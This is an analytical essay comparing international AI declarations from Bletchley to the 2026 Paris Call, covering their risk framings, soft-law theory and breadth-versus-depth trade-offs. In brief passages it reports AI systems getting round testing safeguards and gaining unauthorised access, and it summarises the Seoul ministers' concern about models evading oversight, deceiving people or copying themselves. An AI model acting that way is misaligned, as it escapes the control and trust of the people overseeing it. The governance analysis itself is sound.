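# How International Declarations Frame AI Risk and What Their Signatories Gain

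## The declarations and the words used about them

Since November 2023, governments have endorsed several international declarations on artificial intelligence, none of them legally binding. Most came from a series of summits, first at Bletchley Park in England and later in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Others came from the United Nations or small groups of leaders. The declarations differ on what the main problem with AI is, and each has a different set of signatories.

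In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit, which China did sign, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from the Washington think tank CSIS. A year later both countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The same American administration made both decisions, even though the two texts are similar. Both emphasize sharing the benefits of AI and mention its demand for energy, and neither is binding.

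### What a declaration is

A multilateral declaration is a written statement in which several governments jointly set out principles, concerns or intentions. A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to give each other legal rights and duties. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what the states intended, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want to be bound. However, the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

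The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is working out how to tell binding from nonbinding international agreements. Its drafting committee adopted a provisional definition of nonbinding agreements in 2026, which the committee's chair presented in June (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*). Under this definition, a nonbinding agreement is in writing, its participants are states or international organisations, and it does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A clause declaring the text nonbinding normally settles the matter, unless other provisions contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence of intention case by case. None of the AI summit declarations has such a clause covering the whole text. However, their signatories "resolve", "recognise" and "look forward",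 and the declarations have no provisions for entry into force or settling disputes, which indicates fairly clearly that they are nonbinding.

The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. A nonbinding agreement can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they already have, and it can bind a participant under that country's own law. The committee also excluded private bodies from its topic. The newest AI text, the Paris Call of November 2026, fits that topic awkwardly because company heads signed it alongside heads of government.

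Signing a declaration means less than signing a treaty. A state that signs a treaty usually still has to ratify it to consent to be bound, and a state that joins late accedes under conditions the treaty sets. A declaration requires neither ratification nor accession. The Department of Justice Canada defines declarations as texts that conferences approve and that states do not sign and ratify. The AI summ declarations use looser terms. The Paris statement of 2025 ends with a list of "signatories", the New Delhi text with "endorsing" countries, and the Bletchley declaration with the countries "represented". These labels make no legal difference. Joining late is also easy. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. States do not sign UN General Assembly resolutions, which the Assembly adopts by vote or by consensus.

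A declaration's force is political. The United Nations' thesaurus entry *Declarations* describes a declaration as lacking the force of a legal norm but still expressing a commitment of will. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it will not be taken to court for doing so.

### Five frames

A frame is the way a text defines the problem with AI, and so who should act and how. Five frames recur.

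The catastrophic-risk frame treats AI as a source of severe, possibly irreversible harm, including loss of human control. The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of Finland, cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its proposed remedies include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risk.

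The security frame presents AI as a threat to states and infrastructure through cyberattack, weapons or hostile use. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that the most capable models may make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models* records that Norway's central bank and financial regulator support the warning. Financial supervisors and network defenders are the people who must act in this frame.

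In the inclusion frame, the problem is unequal access to AI. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The proposed remedy is shared resources, skills and a voice in governance. Much of this is called capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the skills, computing power, data and institutions that AI requires.

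The sustainability frame is about AI's effect on energy, the environment and long-term development. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the United States turned down, welcomes an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track how much energy AI uses.

Finally, the opportunity frame presents AI as a source of growth that heavy regulation would endanger. US Vice President JD Vance gave a clear example in Paris, where, according to CSIS, he argued that hasty legislation could kill AI and urged Europeans to be optimistic about the technology.

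Most texts mix these frames. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the best-known statement of catastrophic risk, but it also covers the digital divide and the UN's development goals. In Seoul, leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and their ministers also addressed low-power chips and green data centres. Even the Call for Control advocates stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". The catastrophic-risk and security frames also overlap, since both cover a model that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon.

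The word "security" covers two subjects that governments mostly handle separately. One is the danger that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will misuse AI against a country and its infrastructure, above all for cyberattacks and weapons. The other is the use of AI by a country's own armed forces, for instance to choose targets. The summit texts do not cover military AI, and the Paris statement of 2025 opens with a note that it concerns only civil uses, as at previous summits. Governments discuss military uses at other conferences and in separate UN resolutions. The security frame therefore refers to misuse and cyber threats. However, the New Delhi declaration has a passage on "security in AI systems", which is mainly about making the systems themselves robust and trustworthy.

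### The texts in order

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The table adds the main UN texts and the two calls that followed in the autumn of 2026. Its last column is a judgement about what each text emphasises most.

| Text | Host or initiator | Date | Dominant frame |
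|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Catastrophic risk |
| Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | UN General Assembly | 21 March 2024 | Inclusion |
| Seoul Declaration | South Korea and United Kingdom | 21 May 2024 | None: catastrophic risk, opportunity and inclusion share the text |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and United Kingdom | 22 May 2024 | Catastrophic risk |
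| Resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly | 1 July 2024 | Inclusion |
| Global Digital Compact | United Nations | 22 September 2024 | Inclusion |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | France | 10–11 February 2025 | Inclusion, with sustainability |
| Resolution setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | 26 August 2025 | Inclusion |
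| New Delhi declaration | India | 18–19 February 2026 | Inclusion, with opportunity |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland | 21 September 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | France | 9 November 2026 | Catastrophic risk, with security |

The Seoul summit produced two main texts on consecutive days, one from a small group of leaders and one from a larger group of ministers. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both, along with a statement of intent on safety science that the leaders annexed to their text. The backers of the Call for Control released it outside any summit, as the UN's high-level week opened in New York, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and left it open for other leaders to endorse.

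Two texts are named after Paris and are easy to confuse. The February 2025 statement came from a large summit about the uses of AI. The November 2026 text was backed by a shorter list of governments and companies and focused on the most capable models. The French presidency published this later text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

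### How much a verb promises

Diplomats argue over verbs because the operative verb fixes how much a signatory promises. Here is one invented sentence at four strengths, from the strongest to the weakest:

- We commit to testing frontier AI models before their release.
- We agree on the need to test frontier AI models before their release.
- We recognise the importance of testing frontier AI models before their release.
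- We take note of proposals to test frontier AI models before their release.

A government that commits says what it will do, so outsiders can check later whether it did. Governments that agree on a need state a shared view without settling who will meet it. A government that recognises the importance of testing accepts that the subject matters, which almost any government can do without giving anything up. Taking note is weaker still. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, teaches delegates that taking note of a Secretary-General's report generally signals neither approval nor disapproval, and that taking note of a single paragraph may even convey disagreement.

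No official ranking of these verbs exists. The United Nations guide *Drafting Resolutions* lists 34 common openings for operative paragraphs in alphabetical order, from "accepts" to "urges", and includes neither "commit" nor "recognise". The scale is a rough convention, because a strong verb can introduce a promise with little content. The ministers in Seoul were "committed" to supporting an environment conducive to innovation, which would be a hard promise to break. A weaker verb can also introduce a definite act. In the Paris Call, the signatories "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which is nearly as strong as a commitment. Qualifiers can weaken a strong verb. Developers in the same document commit to supporting outside evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

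Leaders use other verbs, such as "call for" and "encourage", to request action, often by somebody else. The Call for Control likewise addresses its requests to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states, so these requests apply to signatories only as members of those groups.

A weak verb also does not prove a retreat. Leaders in Seoul only "noted" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges announced at their own summit. The Paris statement of 2025 therefore did not weaken the language on that point by having participants "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration is a clearer case of consistently weak wording. In the copy that India's government published for the AI Impact Summit (2026), "take note" introduces voluntary initiatives or guidance six times.

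### Terms for comparing the texts

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a promise about frontier AI covers different models each year. The Bletchley governments defined it as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", and added some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Read literally, that definition sets a fixed minimum at the level of November 2023, which many models have since passed.

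A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its current official name. Britain launched the first at the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it was meant to build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. Days after the Paris summit of 2025, it was renamed the AI Security Institute, and the institutes' joint network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

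Breadth is how many states sign a text, and which ones. Which states sign matters a good deal for frontier AI, because a few countries are home to nearly all the leading developers. Depth is how much signatories commit to beyond what they would do anyway, so it cannot be judged from the wording alone. A commitment to test frontier models adds nothing for a government that already tests them, but it would be demanding for one with no laboratory and no power over developers.

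Dilution is the weakening or loss of a frontier-risk commitment as a text, or a series of texts, adds more aims or more signatories. For example, a commitment is diluted if a small group of states commits to testing and, two summits later, a much larger group merely recognises that testing is important, between paragraphs on schools and electricity. It would not be diluted if the larger group kept the original commitment and added the paragraphs on schools.

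Hardening is movement in the other direction, when a nonbinding promise turns into an institution, a budget, a standard or a law. It is one form of follow-through, which means anything the declaration called for that a government did after signing. Neither term implies that the declaration caused the action. A parliament that makes testing compulsory two years after a summit may have been responding to the summit, or to an accident, an election or a rival country's law.

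## Why governments sign texts that bind nobody

Governments negotiate hard over declarations that no court will enforce. Firms may sign a nonbinding letter of intent on the way to a contract, but *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) notes that large firms rarely leave an important final deal unenforceable, while states routinely do.

### What a soft promise offers

Lawyers call nonbinding texts like these soft law, although they disagree about where it begins and ends. Guzman and Meyer include any nonbinding text that interprets a binding rule or makes a promise on which others base their expectations. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt a finer scale from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. On this scale, an agreement is harder the more firmly it obliges states, the more precise its rules are, and the more power a third party such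 as a court has to apply them. A treaty with vague duties and no court is therefore fairly soft, even though it is binding. The AI declarations are soft on obligation, and no outside body rules on whether a signatory kept its word. Their precision varies more. For example, the promise in the Paris Call of November 2026 to publish evaluation findings in a standard format is quite specific.

Governments can agree on a nonbinding text faster than on a binding one, and they give up less sovereignty by signing it. They can also settle on something while they are still unsure what the technology will do. Guzman and Meyer offer more exact explanations, one of which is that states sometimes need only a common reference point, such as a shared definition. Once they have one, no state gains by departing from it.

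In other cases, states consider the losses that follow a broken promise. A state that violates a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the other parties do not gain what it loses. A binding text therefore increases the group's total loss from each violation, though it also deters some violations. States choose soft law when the expected additional loss outweighs the benefit of that deterrence.

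States may also doubt that a rule written now will suit later conditions. If the rule is not binding, a state can openly depart from it and try to persuade the others to follow, which may be easier than renegotiating a treaty. This fits frontier AI well, because the models a rule is meant to cover change every year.

Nonbinding promises can hold for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II nuclear arms treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. As Guzman and Meyer recount, President Reagan announced that the country would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and for several years both followed them. The limits were generous, though, so following them required little restraint. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to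 grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both sides already planned.

### When keeping a promise proves little

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states mostly comply with their international agreements, with hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept this finding but don't think it shows that enforcement is unimportant, because states choose what to attempt and seldom put much effort into negotiating agreements they expect to break. They illustrate this with an imaginary school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. However, her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

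The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For agreements, that measure is depth, which is how far a text requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe directly what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the text with the situation at signing or with the trend before it. They admit that both estimates are crude.

Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each is tempted to cheat, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. If one state cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a while. With their numbers, a threat to suspend it for two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37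 percent.

Breaking an AI declaration carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, so by this reasoning governments will sign shallow declarations and then comply with them. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, as a warning. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept increasing.

The argument has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles was deep and had no provisions for enforcement, although the paper suggests that political change in the Soviet Union explains much of this. The paper also accepts that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A shallow declaration could therefore still matter if it spread the idea that governments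 should test frontier models before release, but a record of kept promises would not show that it had spread that idea.

### Breadth against depth

Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might agree on more than a large, varied group would. They leave open whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

Suppose ten states differ in the greatest depth they will accept, with limits of 1, 2, and so on up to 10. All signatories must accept the same text, so a text of depth *d* attracts the 11 − *d* states whose limit is at least *d*. Breadth times depth, *d* × (11 − *d*), gives a rough total of what the text obtains. This peaks at *d* = 5.5, so 5 and 6 tie for the highest total among whole-number depths.

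Now suppose that the two states that host frontier developers are the ones with ceilings of 2 and 3.

| Depth of the text | Signatories | Breadth × depth | Developer states that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A text of depth 5 has the highest total and six signatories, but none of them is a developer state. Someone who cares only about frontier AI might multiply depth by the number of developer states that sign, and the best result would be at depth 2, where both sign. The six states that were ready for more would see the change from 5 to 2 as dilution, but it would secure a small promise from developer states that would otherwise make none. The weaker text helps only if it still concerns frontier AI. If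 the negotiators kept the paragraphs on schools and cut the ones on testing, the developer states would have promised nothing about frontier AI.

The text could also offer capacity-building to states that sign. In this example, two states need the help, and it raises their ceilings by 3 each, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 7. The text of depth 5 gains the second state as a signatory, and the total rises from 30 to 35. The first state still stays out, although it would now sign a text of depth 4.

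The offer does not persuade the developer states, which already have chips and engineers. Their ceilings might even fall if they had to pay for it. Each may care more about whether its rival signs. If each is holding back because it fears losing ground, both might accept depth 5 on condition that the other signs too, which training for third countries cannot ensure.

### Different promises for different states

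The trade-off in this example depends on the rule that every state signs the same text. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off can vanish without that rule. If each of the ten states promised as much as its own ceiling allows, the total would be 55, against 30 for the best uniform text. The two developer states would contribute 5 of the 55, and the most ambitious state would not have to lower its promise to include them.

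In Gilligan's own model, broader membership can even deepen the other members' promises. In one example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. One state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each country. If all five join, total pollution falls from 6 units to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third, but this benefits the others enough that they accept much larger cuts. If the four leave out the fifth, total pollution is about 3.5 units, and the four together emit more than they would under the larger treaty.

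However, Gilligan assumes that the treaty starts only if every invited state accepts it, which rules out free riding. In the example, the fifth state would be better off if the others cooperated without it. This is a serious limitation because, as Gilligan acknowledges, real treaties do not normally require every relevant state to ratify. It also matters for AI, since a government may prefer that its rivals test their models carefully while its own companies do as they like.

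Gilligan's cases fit the theory reasonably well. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals allowed members to have different levels of emissions, and its negotiators could get a deal without excluding reluctant states. The European Union's monetary union, by contrast, needed a single money supply, and governments argued over whether a committed core should go first.

Later research has complicated the trade-off without settling it:

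- Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the simple version "probably misleading", because depth has several dimensions.
- Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups face the trade-off in their initial agreements, when preferences differ most, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.
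- *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, on the world trade regime, separates what members promise on paper from how much they actually cooperate.
- *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. A coalition in this model can start small and grow.

AI declarations mostly ask all signatories to endorse the same sentences, so the uniform rule describes them fairly well. Commitments could instead vary by state. States with frontier developers could promise to test models, while others promised to report incidents or train inspectors. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, find that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives, because some states find compliance harder than others, but that tailored deals require many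 more negotiations. A two-day summit leaves little time for those.

### Vague wording and the choice of forum

Diplomats who want one text for everybody can accommodate differences more easily by choosing wording that each government can interpret as it likes. "Trustworthy AI" could mean software that rarely fails, systems that respect privacy, or models that stay under human control. Governments with any of these interpretations can sign, and they can put off arguing over what they agreed to until somebody has to act.

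In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) tested how an agreement's wording affects what governments do after adopting it. This is hard to test because negotiators usually save vague language for controversial tasks, so poor results may reflect the controversy rather than the wording. Linos and Pegram found an unusual exception in the Paris Principles of 1991, which describe how countries should set up national human rights institutions. According to Good Authority, a handful of practitioners drafted the principles in a couple of days, and governments had no chance to weaken them before adopting them in full in a nonbinding General Assembly resolution in 1993.

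Linos and Pegram compared 22 safeguards in the human rights institutions of 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firmly worded terms closely. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states ignored the task or reduced their efforts. This is among the best evidence that a nonbinding text can affect what governments do, and it suggests that wording is worth fighting over. A hedged sentence on AI testing might attract more signatories, but some of them might do little in response. Still, setting up a human rights office is a much more familiar task than overseeing frontier AI, and the states in the study were not under competitive pressure to avoid it.

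Some vagueness may also be useful. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. A precise rule about the models of 2023 might not cover an AI agent in 2026. A vague purpose can still apply after such a change, but a government can also use it as an excuse. It therefore matters which part of an AI declaration is vague. The phrase "the most capable models at any given time" is a flexible description of what to test, whereas "where appropriate" leaves open whether to test at all.

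States that dislike a text can also take the subject to another forum. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states agree, they tend to use soft and hard law together, with one building on the other. When they disagree, they look for the forum that suits them best and may promote new texts to undermine the existing ones. Weaker states do the same where they can. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

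Governments can issue declarations on AI in many forums. A summit host decides whom to invite and leads the drafting, so it has a large say in how the text frames AI. At the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, and most members have no frontier developer but would like access to AI. A few like-minded leaders can also publish a call on their own. A new text on inclusion may simply fill a gap left by an earlier text on safety, but its sponsors may also hope to shift attention away from a subject on which they have little influence or much to lose. Readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

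### The ozone precedent

The best case for starting with a broad agreement comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, governments could not agree on specific controls for the chemicals that damage it. They settled in 1985 for the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty with no binding reduction goals, as the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains. Its members agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring, but the lack of controls disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

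Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. According to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the protocol's main demand on industrialised countries was that they freeze and then halve their production and use of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, credits the protocol's success with spreading what GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* calls the convention-protocol approach. Governments first agree on broad objectives, then negotiate the controls later, when they know more.

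An optimist can see the AI summits as the start of the same process, in which early declarations establish that the risk is real, a scientific panel collects evidence, and strict rules follow. But several things that helped in the ozone case are missing or uncertain for AI.

The Vienna Convention was binding, though it required little. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* records that its negotiators also agreed to reconvene within two years to negotiate a protocol with targets and timelines. An invitation to the next AI summit is not an equivalent commitment. After the convention was signed, scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which gave governments a visible reason to hurry. AI incidents may have a similar effect, but governments can dispute what an incident means more easily than they could dispute the ozone hole.

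Who joined also mattered. The Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Gilligan notes that these members were few but accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption. The equivalent in the ten-state example would be getting both developer states to sign first and leaving the others for later.

Even the Montreal Protocol may have required less change than it appears to. Downs and colleagues cite economists who argue that it mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and most of the cuts came before ratification. The path from Vienna to Montreal therefore shows that a broad, weak text does not prevent a stronger one, but it is harder to tell how much the weak text helped.

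### Does one risk crowd out another?

Dilution depends partly on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Critics of the catastrophic-risk frame have long said that it does. A few months before the Bletchley summit, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. The essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. The opposite worry about the Paris and New Delhi texts is that talk of inclusion and energy draws attention away from catastrophic risk.

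Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' version in three online survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Different groups saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

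Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

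In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This suggests distraction, but after adjustment the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was compatible with no effect. Across all groups in that study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Overall, this is decent evidence against a strong distraction effect on the public, but it does not rule out a small one.

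These results may not apply to diplomats. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly without giving anything up, but a delegation has limited time and may have to drop a paragraph on testing to get one on data centres. Diplomats also follow instructions from their capitals, so one who is very worried about loss of control can still agree to drop the sentence about it. Survey respondents read only a few headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, which is a poor approximation of exposure to years of summit agendas. The published studies also tested whether existential risk distracts from immediate harms, while the fear about the later declarations is that immediate harms distract from existential risk.

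*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into causal steps and gives reasons to doubt each one. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both. The opposite claim, that sustainability displaced frontier risk at a summit, likewise requires showing that negotiators would otherwise have kept the frontier language.

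A different kind of experiment suggests why a host might change a summit's focus even if worrying about one AI risk doesn't make people worry less about others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A politician who wants voters to care about a summit therefore has a reason to put jobs on the agenda, whatever experts think is most dangerous.

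Researchers could study specialists in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. With negotiators, the useful outcome to measure would be which paragraph they keep when they cannot keep them all.

### What dilution and hardening predict

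Drafts, signatures and later government action can help to tell dilution from hardening. The two hypotheses differ most clearly on the following points.

| Evidence | Dilution | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and successive texts | Negotiators delete or soften frontier commitments as they add aims or seek more signatories | Frontier commitments survive the additions, and later texts give them deadlines, standards or responsible bodies |
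| Signatures | More states sign as the frontier content weakens, and key states leave when it strengthens | States that signed a weak text go on to sign stronger ones, including states with frontier developers |
| Follow-through | Governments do what they had already planned, or act mainly on the added aims | Governments create institutions, budgets, standards or laws for frontier risk that they had not planned before |

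Some evidence that seems decisive is consistent with both explanations. A longer list of signatories could mean that negotiators removed the text's substance, or that they were building a coalition for stricter rules. A missing sentence may have moved to another document, or governments may have already carried out the commitment in it. Drafts are more informative than final texts because they can show that a commitment was proposed and then removed while a particular state was objecting.

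Both processes can also happen at once. A small group of states could turn its early promises into laws on testing while the summit series that produced those promises moves on to other subjects. Shaffer and Pollack's argument suggests that relations between powerful states will influence which process dominates. If the United States, China and the European Union want similar things, non-binding texts can prepare the way for binding ones. Otherwise, each has a reason to back the declaration that suits it.

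The declarations may also make little difference either way, and laws passed after a summit may have other causes. The best test of hardening is therefore a state that had no plans to examine frontier models before it signed but then funded a laboratory to do so, while its neighbours that had not signed did nothing.

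## How the declarations describe the danger

If governments weakened their promises on frontier AI as the summits went on, the adopted texts should show it. The summits produced five texts, starting with the Bletchley Declaration. Two came from Seoul: the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which national leaders agreed, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which followed a day later. The other two are the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

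Two texts from July 2025 are useful comparisons because they came from outside the summit series. The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, issued a statement on the global governance of AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts the English version. Both mainly use the inclusion frame, so they help to show whether a text that focuses on sharing AI can still address its dangers.

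### Which subjects appear

In the table, "yes" means the text mentions the subject explicitly. "Catastrophic harm" includes the "severe risks" in the Seoul ministers' statement. "Energy or environment" covers only AI's own footprint, not hopes that AI will help with the climate. "Role for the UN" means a part in governing AI, so a reference to the UN's development goals does not count. "Follow-up" means a named meeting or process at which governments would return to the subject.

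| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi | BRICS | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Capability thresholds | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Misuse | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy or environment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
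| Unequal access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| National sovereignty | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role for the UN | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are borderline. The BRICS leaders want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and the Chinese plan lists controllability among its aims, but neither text describes an AI system getting out of control. The BRICS leaders also refer to "fundamental rights" where the summit texts have "human rights". The Bletchley governments did not invoke sovereignty, but they accepted a milder version of the idea, that policies would differ with national circumstances.

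Unequal access is the only subject that all seven texts mention. The Bletchley declaration therefore already covered inclusion, and the Paris statement differed by omitting catastrophic harm, loss of control and misuse. The Seoul ministerial statement covered eight of the ten subjects, from biological weapons to low-power chips, so a text can add subjects without dropping frontier risk.

### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

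The Bletchley Declaration, which uses the word "catastrophic" once, describes two routes to serious harm from frontier AI. People might misuse a model deliberately, or there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for a model doing something its makers did not want. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and disinformation that AI makes worse. The reason they gave was that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

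*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) compares the declaration with earlier multilateral texts and finds that nearly all its general concerns, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, had already appeared in agreements like the OECD's principles on AI. The passage on frontier models was new. However, the paper overstates one point when it says the governments gave developers "primary" responsibility for safety. The declaration says developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" and doesn't specify how the rest is divided.

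Even the frontier passage is worded more cautiously than what scientists were writing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects American, Chinese and joint statements, and quotes Bletchley alongside the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings. Participants in those dialogues warned in 2024 of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In 2023 they had asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which anyone with access to a company's accounts could check, whereas the Bletchley Declaration sets no numerical targets.

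The leaders in Seoul hardly described the danger, referring to a "broad range of risks" before moving on to governance. Their ministers' statement the next day has the most detailed account of frontier risk in any of the seven texts. One severe risk was that a model could meaningfully help a terrorist or other non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was that a model could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without anyone's permission. The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A capability is something a model can do and a propensity is something it tends to do, so a test for one can miss the other.

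The ministers also discussed thresholds, meaning levels at which a model would pose a severe risk if nobody took precautions. An evaluator defines a worrying capability, such as giving expert help with a pathogen, and measures how much of that capability a model has without safeguards. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards bring the risk back down. The ministers did not set any thresholds themselves.

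The main problems in the Paris statement are digital divides, concentrated markets, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs. It links the word "risks" to only one subject, the integrity of information, and does not mention frontier models, weapons or human control.

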